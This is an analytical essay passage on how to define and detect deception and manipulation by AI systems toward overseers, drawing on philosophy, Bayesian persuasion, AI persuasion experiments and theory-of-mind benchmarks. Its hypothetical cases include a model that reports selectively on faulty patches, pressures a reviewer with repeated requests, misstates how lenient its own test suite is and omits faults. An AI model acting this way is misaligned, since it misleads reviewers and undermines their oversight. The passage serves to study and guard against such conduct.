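Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, propose a measure that can include both standards. They call a speaker deceptive if the listener would have done better by never interacting with the speaker. The listener's regret is

Regret = E[r_L | prior beliefs] − E[r_L | beliefs after the messages]

where r_L is the listener's reward, added up over the interaction. A positive result means deception, zero is neutral and a negative result is altruistic. (The formula in the paper has the two terms in the opposite order, which doesn't match the explanation in its text.) The reward can measure how well the listener's decisions turn out or how accurate the listener's beliefs are.

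Suppose a reviewer gains 1 by approving a sound patch, loses 1 by approving a faulty one and gets 0 for rejecting either. Without a report, the reviewer approves half the time. We measure regret by the reviewer's decisions.

| Patch | Report | Reviewer's average payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Selective | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| Faulty | Full | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Sound, with a harmless warning | Mentions the warning | 0.60 | −0.10 |
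| Sound, with a harmless warning | Denies the warning | 0.95 | −0.45 |

The measure classifies the faulty patch correctly, but it scores the lie about the warning as more altruistic than the truth. If honestly mentioning the warning lowered the chance of approval to 40%, the measure would even classify the honest mention as deceptive, with a regret of 0.10.

*Formalizing Deception*, a post that defines deception in a similar way, acknowledges both problems. In its example, a police officer named Alice questions a suspect named Bob, and an observer who knows the truth decides which of Alice's observations she would be better off without. If Bob is innocent but was the last person to see the victim alive, his honest admission of this may count as deceptive, while a false alibi that helps Alice reach the right verdict won't. The post defends the definition by arguing that Alice cares more about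 deciding correctly than about having an accurate picture. But an overseer often needs the accurate picture too, since it may affect later decisions.

Measuring regret by beliefs would catch the lie about the warning, as long as the measure includes beliefs about the warning. People's judgments of deception also seem to follow beliefs more closely than outcomes. Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people conversations from a house sale, a visit to a nutritionist and small talk between colleagues, and asked how deceptive each one was.

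| Scenario | Correlation of ratings with decision regret | With belief regret | With both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The researchers used regression to fit the combined measure to people's ratings, which gave it an advantage. If they tested it on the same ratings, it could hardly have done worse than either part alone. Even so, most of the correlations are modest. The researchers also leave open whether it is deceptive to make someone's beliefs slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect a decision.

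Regret also depends on the baseline. Like belief misalignment, it is zero when silence leaves a reviewer's misplaced trust unchanged. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) instead compares the victim's decision with the decision of someone who can see through the deception. A reviewer who understood the approval-seeker would know that it sends full reports on sound patches, so they would take a selective report as proof of a fault. They would reject the patch for a payoff of 0, so under this baseline the selective report causes a regret of 0.85 instead of 0.35.

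### Deception without damage

In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, economist Joel Sobel (2023) defines deception as causing worse beliefs than another available message would have caused. He defines damage separately, as the lower payoff someone gets by acting on worse beliefs. He treats damage as a consequence of deception rather than part of its definition.

One of his examples is Volkswagen, which advertised its diesel cars as clean while fitting them with devices that cheated on government emissions tests. The deception is that buyers were wrong about the cars, and the damage is that some bought a car they wouldn't otherwise have wanted. Someone who cared only about the price would have been deceived but not damaged.

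Sobel also points out that a listener may be better off with some deception than with no communication. The patch example roughly illustrates this. If half of all patches are sound, a reviewer who trusts an approval-seeking system averages (0.95 − 0.85)/2 = 0.05 per patch, compared with 0 for ignoring its reports, even though the system misleads the reviewer about every faulty patch. With an accuracy-seeking system, the reviewer would average 0.425. An overseer who judged a system only by whether its reports improved decisions on average could therefore accept one that deceives whenever its work is faulty.

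His definition is stricter than regret in some ways. Silence about the faulty patch counts as deceptive, and so does a selective report that raises the reviewer's confidence in a sound patch to 85% when a full report would have raised it to 95%.

With only two possibilities, such as sound and faulty, it is easy to say which of two beliefs is worse. With more, Sobel shows that the answer depends on what decisions the listener might make. In the case of the harmless warning, the truth is that the patch is sound and has a warning. The honest report leaves the reviewer 60% confident of exactly this. The lie leaves the reviewer 95% confident that the patch is sound without a warning, and 5% confident that it is faulty without one. Three of Sobel's definitions give three different verdicts:

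- If the reviewer only has to approve or reject the patch, the honest report is the more deceptive one, because it makes the right decision less likely.
- If we compare the probability that each report leads the reviewer to assign to the exact truth, the lie is more deceptive, at 0% against 60%.
- Under what he calls strong deception, neither is more deceptive. A belief is worse in this sense only if mixing it with certainty about the truth would produce the other belief. Sobel proves that this holds exactly when the worse belief is never better for any decision and is worse for at least one.

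An overseer who uses a report only to approve or reject a patch might accept the first definition. But overseers also use reports to decide which tools to trust and what to inspect next, and a false statement about a warning could mislead them about both.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, counts an agent as deceptive if what it tells the user is materially misleading about the task, its actions or the results. Failing at the task isn't deceptive in itself, and neither is leaving it incomplete if the agent admits this. By that standard, a model that can't repair a patch but reports the fault in full has behaved honestly.

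## The line at how the belief is changed

A model can get the right decision from a reviewer in the wrong way. Suppose it has written a sound software patch and asks for approval forty times in one afternoon, until the reviewer gives in without reading the code. The reviewer has no false beliefs and the patch works, so someone judging only by accuracy or outcomes would find no fault. But the reviewer would have approved a faulty patch under the same pressure, so the approval is no longer evidence about the code.

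Two related tests concern how an influence works rather than its outcome. Under what we can call the reasons test, influence is acceptable if it gives the listener reasons and evidence, and unacceptable if it exploits errors or applies pressure. Under the disclosure test, influence is acceptable if it would still work after the listener found out how it works.

### Reasons, tricks and pressure

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. Irving could now exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, nag her, or threaten to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what the tactics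 have in common.

One view is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. But all of Irving's tactics leave Tonya thinking about what to do, so a strict version of this view excludes them all. A version that covers any non-rational influence is too broad, because it includes graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview. Moti Gorin instead describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which it can do without bypassing anyone's rationality. The forty requests fit this description, because they would work equally well for a sound patch and a faulty one.

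Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. The same applies to attention, which goes wrong when someone concentrates on what is less relevant to the choice. A model could describe three formatting problems at length and mention a security hole in half a sentence. Everything the reviewer believes as a result might be true, but the reviewer might still look in the wrong place. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such cases by what the influencer thinks is relevant or by what is actually relevant. If the model sincerely thinks the formatting matters more, it manipulates the reviewer only on the second view.

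Framing is a harder case. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Defenders of deliberate framing point out that a surgeon has to present the figures somehow. Noggle replies that a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, a model has to describe its test results somehow, but that doesn't entitle it to pick whichever description is most likely to win approval.

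Pressure need not involve trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the relationship friendly, without being convinced. Noggle has since proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes, because people who give in to pressure act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition covers every case. Anne Barnhill thinks that for many practical purposes we can skip the definition, identify what worries us about an influence and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. An overseer could forbid repeated requests this way, without first settling on a definition.

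Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This description fits AI systems awkwardly, because any system that chooses messages for their predicted effects uses reasons as levers, even an honest tutor. But Mills adds that a bad reason can work as well for a manipulator as a good one, or better. An honest tutor would teach a valid proof even if a fallacious one convinced students faster. The reasons test therefore depends on whether the system's rule for choosing messages would allow a bad reason that worked.

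### Would it survive disclosure?

The disclosure test comes from philosophers who define manipulation as covert influence. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how the influence works. In 2005 Alan Strudler described a kind of influence that works "only because the person is unaware" of the chain of events behind it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation more broadly, as influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of.

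These definitions give different results for a tutor who picks an example by predicting a student's mistakes. The student may not know why the tutor chose it, so the influence is partly hidden. But learning the reason wouldn't make the example less convincing, so it passes Strudler's version.

An influence can also keep working after it is disclosed, even if the listener doesn't approve of it. A reviewer who knows about framing effects may still feel more comfortable with "passes 90% of tests" than "fails 10%". Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore count someone who knows about an influence as persuaded only if they meaningfully assent to it, and as coerced if they don't.

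Some AI developers' published rules combine the two tests. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution that it treats as the final authority on how it wants its Claude models to behave. It tells Claude never to "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", and gives false urgency, exploiting emotions, threats and dishonest persuasion techniques as examples. This is a reasons test that covers both trickery and pressure. Claude must also avoid any deception that could do users real harm or "that they would object to". Users can't object to a deception they don't know about, so Claude has to imagine what they would say if they found out. Businesses that build products on Claude can't override these defaults.

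Another default in the constitution requires Claude to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. An overseer could likewise require each report to list what it leaves out.

The table compares the two tests on five cases. "Works" means the influence would still work after disclosure, and "accepted" means the listener would also agree to it.

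| Case | Reasons test | Disclosure test |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor picks an example by predicting a student's mistakes | Passes | Works and accepted |
| A model asks for approval until the reviewer gives in | Fails | Works but not accepted |
| A host smiles to calm a nervous guest | Unclear, since a smile isn't a reason | Might stop working, but probably accepted |
| A human simulator tells a reviewer what the reviewer would believe anyway | Fails, if the reviewer takes the answer as independent evidence | Stops working |
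| A model submits a patch just before a rule approves it automatically | Doesn't apply, since no belief changes | Works but not accepted |

The disclosure test catches the human simulator, which a test of intent would miss. A reviewer who learned that an answer was only a prediction of the reviewer's own opinion would stop treating it as evidence about the patch.

The automatic approval resembles a case from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal, and a police officer who believes him asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require his admission. A test about beliefs can protect the officer, but it can't help the psychiatrist, who isn't fooled and needs better rules.

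### Incentive, intent and harm

Covertness is one of four marks of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues discuss, and each has problems.

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It might still never learn to do so, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by luck.
- It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Without this condition, a harmful message that a system tried once at random during training could count as manipulation. But checking for intent may require reading the system's objective and world model, which is difficult in language models.
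- Its influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of it. Most people know little about how an AI system makes decisions or how its developers trained it, and it isn't clear which kinds of ignorance matter.
- It does harm if the person would have been better off without its action. This requires a baseline. If any large change from a person's starting point counts as harm, a news service harms its readers by informing them.

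To avoid the question of harm, some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would classify a system that chooses the order of math exercises as manipulative, though such a system can only be useful if it changes what students believe. They also treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since someone can manipulate without causing a false belief.

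Covertness is easier to regulate than the other three, but not a reliable substitute for them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that more covertness will lead to more manipulation on average, but that relying on covertness backfires in some cases. A rule against hidden influence would still allow a model to nag its reviewer openly.

### The prosecutor's investigation

An example from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow raises a different difficulty. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if that reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can design any investigation, but the judge knows the design and sees the result, whatever it is. This is the standard illustration of Bayesian persuasion, in which one party influences another by choosing what evidence will exist.

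Suppose the investigation incriminates a guilty defendant with probability a and an innocent one with probability b. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief in guilt after an incriminating result is

0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

This is at least 50% when 0.7b is at most 0.3a. The chance of a conviction, 0.3a + 0.7b, is then at most 0.6a. The prosecutor does best with a = 1 and b = 3/7, which gives a conviction 60% of the time.

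A more complicated investigation can't raise the conviction rate above 60%. A rational judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the original 30%. If the judge convicts with probability p, and is at least 50% confident of guilt each time, those cases alone contribute at least 0.5p to the average. So 0.5p can't exceed 0.3, which means p can't exceed 0.6.

The table shows what happens to 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty.

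| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best design | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants, even though the judge reasons correctly. Half of the defendants with incriminating results are guilty, so the judge is right to put the probability of guilt at 50%. The judge's beliefs also become more accurate on average, and their expected distance from the truth falls from 0.42 to 0.30. But the judge decides correctly no more often than without an investigation.

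The design passes the reasons test on most accounts of manipulation. The evidence is genuine, since an incriminating result is more than twice as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, and nobody tricks or pressures the judge. It is less clear whether the design passes on Massimo Renzo's account, which holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason in order to stop them from responding adequately to their reasons. The prosecutor uses the judge's reasoning, but whether the judge responds adequately depends on whether "reasons" means the available evidence or the actual facts, an ambiguity Noggle raises about accounts of this kind.

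The design would also still work if it were disclosed, because the judge already knows everything about it. If the judge also had to approve the design, the answer would depend on the alternatives. A judge with no other source of evidence loses nothing by accepting the investigation, but one who knows that the prosecutor could have found out the truth would want the prosecutor to do that instead.

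The investigation should pass a test for manipulation, since the judge ends up with exactly the belief that the evidence supports. It would still be poor oversight because an interested party decides what to investigate, and a rule about honest influence doesn't address that.

The same thing can happen when a model designs the tests for its own work. Suppose 30% of its patches are sound, and it writes a test suite that passes every sound patch and three in seven faulty ones. A reviewer who knows this will be 50% confident in a patch that passes. If the model instead claims that only 5% of faulty patches pass, a reviewer who believes it will be about 90% confident (0.30/(0.30 + 0.035)). Disclosing the true design would remove the false confidence but wouldn't improve the suite. To improve it, the reviewer would have to choose the tests or give the job to someone with no stake in the result.

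The judge could also demand more evidence. If the judge convicted only at 90% confidence, the same argument would limit convictions to 0.3/0.9, or a third of defendants. The prosecutor's best design would then convict all 30 guilty people and only about three innocent ones. This works only if the prosecutor believes the judge will stick to the standard, even when that means acquitting someone who is 80% likely to be guilty.

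### What persuades people in conversation

Experiments suggest that language models persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their results with a control group's.

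Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Giving models or their training process information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, added only 0.4 points on average. Knowing about the listener in advance seems to matter less than having a lot to say, although a model can also learn about the listener during the conversation.

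This looks like persuasion by reasons, except that the information was often wrong, and the most persuasive methods tended to make it less accurate. Across all conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the version of GPT-4o released in March 2025, it rated 62% as accurate when the model was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions.

One of the training methods closely matches the split between a belief predictor and a selection rule. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the model scored at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. Among the open models in the experiment, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The selection rule neither favored false claims as such nor excluded them.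 Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to them. By that definition, this procedure seems manipulative even when the reply it sends is true.

The errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

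*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people who didn't learn whether their partner was human. In the first three, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinions compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

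| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Coaching reduced AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the AI systems in each experiment, but the debaters' own improvement wasn't statistically significant.

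The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it writes and how fast, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the cause, because length and speed changed too.

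Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Either would count as giving reasons, provided the claims were true. Third, people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which a persuader could exploit with weak arguments. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, so even when every claim is accurate, we can't tell whether the conversations pass the reasons test.

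In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain what donations achieve, but people also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on emotional appeals, anticipated regret and getting them to commit step by step. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so they don't show that Claude used these tactics.

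When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's long, fast messages may have given people less chance to think of objections, and opinions formed without much scrutiny tend not to last. But AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, which is slight evidence against that explanation.

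### When the model knows more than the overseer

To apply the reasons test, someone must judge whether the reasons are good, and listeners in these experiments mostly couldn't. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Knowing more about an issue protected people only somewhat. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. A professional reviewer might do better than these volunteers, but not necessarily on a patch that only the model understands.

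An overseer can check some of the claims. If 30% of the claims in a report are false, checking five at random will reveal at least one false one about 83% of the time. Software can do part of this work, since the automated fact-checker's ratings in the 2025 experiments correlated at 0.84 with professionals' ratings. But checking claims wouldn't catch a report made up of true but misleadingly chosen statements, and neither a person nor a program can check a claim if only the model has the evidence.

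An overseer could also limit how much a model writes, so that someone has time to check every claim. The experiment with short, slow messages suggests that this would reduce the model's persuasive advantage. But the limit would also remove useful information from honest reports, and it wouldn't stop an approval-seeking model from filling its few sentences with favorable facts.

An overseer can apply the disclosure test without knowing whether the patch is sound. One group of reviewers could read a report, while another read the same report and an account of how the model chose it. If the second group was much less confident, the report's influence depended on what the first group didn't know. With the misdescribed test suite, the two groups would be about 90% and 50% confident. Any such account might make reviewers suspicious, so the overseer should run the same comparison on reports that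 the model chose for accuracy and see whether confidence falls there too.

Researchers have begun to study disclosure in this way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that exposes a model's manipulative tactics during a conversation, and uses changes in people's beliefs to judge whether the interface counteracts those tactics. The effect of disclosure depends on what the listener learns. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, but listeners learn from such a label only who wrote a message, not how the writer chose it.

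The overseer also needs a true account to disclose. If the model writes that account, it may choose its words for their effect there too. Records of the tests it ran, the results it left out and the drafts it rejected would be harder to slant, as long as something other than the model keeps them. They would show what the model did but not always why. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI system may use different concepts from people, so that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence anyone, even when it has that effect. An overseer could then have a complete record of the system's computation and still not know what to tell the reviewer.

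## What theory-of-mind tests show about language models

An overseer who can't read a model's reasoning can still test what the model can do. Psychologists have long tested children's theory of mind, and researchers have recently given many of the same tests to language models. Most of these tests measure whether a model can predict what someone believes or will do. Fewer measure whether it can use that prediction, which both deceiving and tutoring require.

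### The false-belief task

In the best-known test, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she didn't see the move. Anyone who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

In 2023 Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. Tomer Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that small changes to the stories reversed the results. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" misleads the person who finds it. Ullman made the bag transparent so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the original version but didn't recognize that the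 person would now believe the bag contained popcorn. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score.

Kosinski later had a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new stories, so that models couldn't have memorized them. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-old children do. A broader comparison by Strachan and colleagues in 2024 found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than them on tests of irony and other non-literal language.

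The transparent bag may also have tested something other than theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story step by step and found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. That failure is a gap in common sense about containers, but it would still concern an overseer, because a model that misjudges what a reviewer can see will also misjudge what the reviewer believes.

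Some later models fail in the opposite direction. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reproduces scores on reworded stories about moved objects, some of which leave a character with a false belief and some with a true one. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 99.5% on the false-belief stories at its highest effort setting but only 28.5% on the true-belief ones, and o1-preview scored 100% and 36%. A system that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100% on the false-belief stories and 0% on the true-belief ones, so a false-belief score means little without the matching true-belief score.

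Even a good score on both kinds of story wouldn't show how a model reached its answers. As with Harold and the food truck, a model could answer correctly by using the rule that people look where they last saw something. Riemer and colleagues point out in *Position* (2024) that a system can make the best possible predictions without forming any description of another agent's mental state. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose suitable actions in response. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a player who correctly predicts that an opponent will play rock but still plays scissors.

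### Knowing what Mary knows

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks three questions about each of its short stories. In one story, Mary picks up a sealed can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the checkout. Some of the chips inside are moldy. Is Mary aware of the mold? Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? If she pays, was that reasonable?

The stories never state that the person is unaware of the problem, so a model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can. Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 stories set in places like shops, hospitals and offices. They kept the 1,147 that three human annotators approved in every respect, then tested 21 models. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

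| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

People who answered the same three questions about 50 of the stories were much more consistent across them. The models have improved unevenly. GPT-5, from August 2025, did worse at predicting and judging behavior than o1-preview, which is almost a year older.

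Scores far below 50% reflect a consistent error rather than guessing. GPT-4o usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as though she knew about the mold. Rewording the question didn't help much. Gu and colleagues tried it on three models, and none scored above 30% with any wording. In another story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake inside. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what the neighbor would do, it decided that he would keep his distance and call animal control, even though it had all the facts it needed to see that he didn't know about the snake.

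The high awareness scores also need some caution, because every story is about someone who doesn't know the important fact, so the right answer is always no. A model that always said no would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, which is hard to explain if the question measures only skill. Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a correct prediction about someone who knows the facts could come from the facts alone, but the o3-mini results show what a test can miss without such stories.

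Prompting can close much of the gap between recognizing a belief and applying it. When Gu and colleagues included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness in the prompt, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. The same reminder raised GPT-4o's judgment score to only 42.2%. Telling the models to think step by step helped less. But when Gu and colleagues combined the reminder with an instruction to consider what each person was aware of, all three models they tried averaged over 94% across the three questions.

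In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) studied this kind of recovery in three smaller open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for predicting behavior from 28.9% to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question brought it to 69.7%. An answered example raised the prediction score to 66.0% but lowered the judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The help might have supplied some of the necessary knowledge, so Saxena and colleagues don't conclude that the model had it all along. They also found that the gap depends on the test, ranging from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but never exceeding 9 points on a test called OpenToM.

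A gap like this could produce omissions that look like deception. Gu and colleagues imagine an assistant that has read about a banned growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. Its user, a professional athlete, eats there regularly. The assistant assumes he knows about the hormone, predicts he will refuse the burger, and doesn't warn him. Similarly, a model that found a fault in a software patch might leave it out of its report because it wrote as though the reviewer already knew.

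To test whether a model left a fault out of its report by mistake or to win approval, an overseer could remind it that the reviewer hasn't seen the fault. If the model then reported the fault, the omission was probably an oversight. An approval-seeking model would have no reason to change its report, unless it took the reminder as a sign that someone was checking.

### Finding out what a listener wants

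In SimpleToM, even applying a belief only means making another prediction. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a test in which a persuader must change someone's mind. The persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things the target may like, dislike or not care about. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five.

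In one game about AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target will switch to A after learning that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes AI systems less safe, which the target dislikes. But if the target also learns that B speeds up development and increases public trust, it will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the facts about A and C and withhold the two about B.

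The target is a simple program that always picks the proposal that best fits its values and the information it has. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers anything, and flattery and emotional appeals don't affect it. The persuader can see the target's values and information in the revealed condition but has to ask about them in the hidden condition.

A persuader could win by luck. If it states n of the nine facts at random, possibly with repeats, its chance of winning is

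P_win = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that would spoil the case. The part in brackets is the chance of then including both facts the target needs to hear. The result is highest at n = 6, at 7.5%, which Moore and colleagues rounded up to a chance level of 10%.

In the hidden condition, 124 people won 29% of their games, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than chance. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the newer model o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* and found the same pattern, with o3 winning 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones.

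The conversations suggest why o3 failed. In hidden games, it asked an average of 4.7 questions about the target's knowledge or values and stated 5.3 facts. A persuader who stated five facts at random would win about 7% of the time, so o3 did about as well as if it had ignored the answers. People asked an average of 6.1 questions and stated 2.5 facts. Moore and colleagues infer that people build a causal model of the target, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves. They acknowledge other explanations, including that o3 has trouble with long plans and that its habits are poorly suited to a partner who volunteers so little.

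People did no better when they could see the target's mental states. Working out which facts to reveal seems to have limited them more than finding out what the target wanted. Some people won every game they played, while others won none.

The persuader in MindGames succeeds only if the target makes a choice that it would not have made with full information, so winning resembles sending a selective report more than giving a lesson. But a tutor also has to ask questions, to find out what a student already knows before choosing an example. A model that states facts without regard to the answers would be bad at both tutoring and deceiving, so a low score in the hidden condition isn't evidence of good intentions.

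It is also only slightly reassuring about deception, because an overseer often resembles a target in the revealed condition. Developers publish review criteria and train models on overseers' judgments, and overseers explain why they rejected earlier work. When given that kind of information, o3 was already about three times as successful as people.

### Persuading people without asking

The follow-up study replaced the program with people. In one experiment, 152 participants acted as persuaders or as targets with assigned values. In another, 79 participants took these roles, but the targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

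| Target | What the persuader sees | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 no longer did significantly worse than human persuaders in the hidden condition, and it did significantly better in the revealed one. But the samples are small. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half the games, mostly because targets hadn't started with the choice that best fitted their values, and the 94% comes from only 18 games.

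This success didn't depend on finding out more about the target. In hidden games against people with assigned values, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games. The people chose o3's proposal in 51% of those games. The researchers calculated that the program would have chosen it in 2% of them after hearing the same facts.

People may have been easier to persuade for several reasons. They often volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 didn't have to ask. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program always kept its first choice, but a person might give in to the persuader. Some conversations also changed what the target valued. In one, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, trying to change how much the target cared about safety rather than supply missing information.

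Judged by their assigned values, the targets who had them almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so they weren't simply making mistakes. In some games, one proposal suited both sides better than the target's first choice, and two people who cooperate can find that proposal.

Persuasive success is therefore poor evidence that a model has planned around its listener's beliefs. A model can change many people's minds by making a lot of familiar arguments that would work on almost anyone. Consistent with this, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model about its listener in advance barely helped.

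### Arranging what others see

Other recent results are more favorable to the models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce specific beliefs in fictional characters by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Olivia wrongly believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, a model can bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and then move it to another room. To give her a true belief, the model only has to let her see where the machine is. Harder goals involve several beliefs at once, or beliefs about what another character believes.

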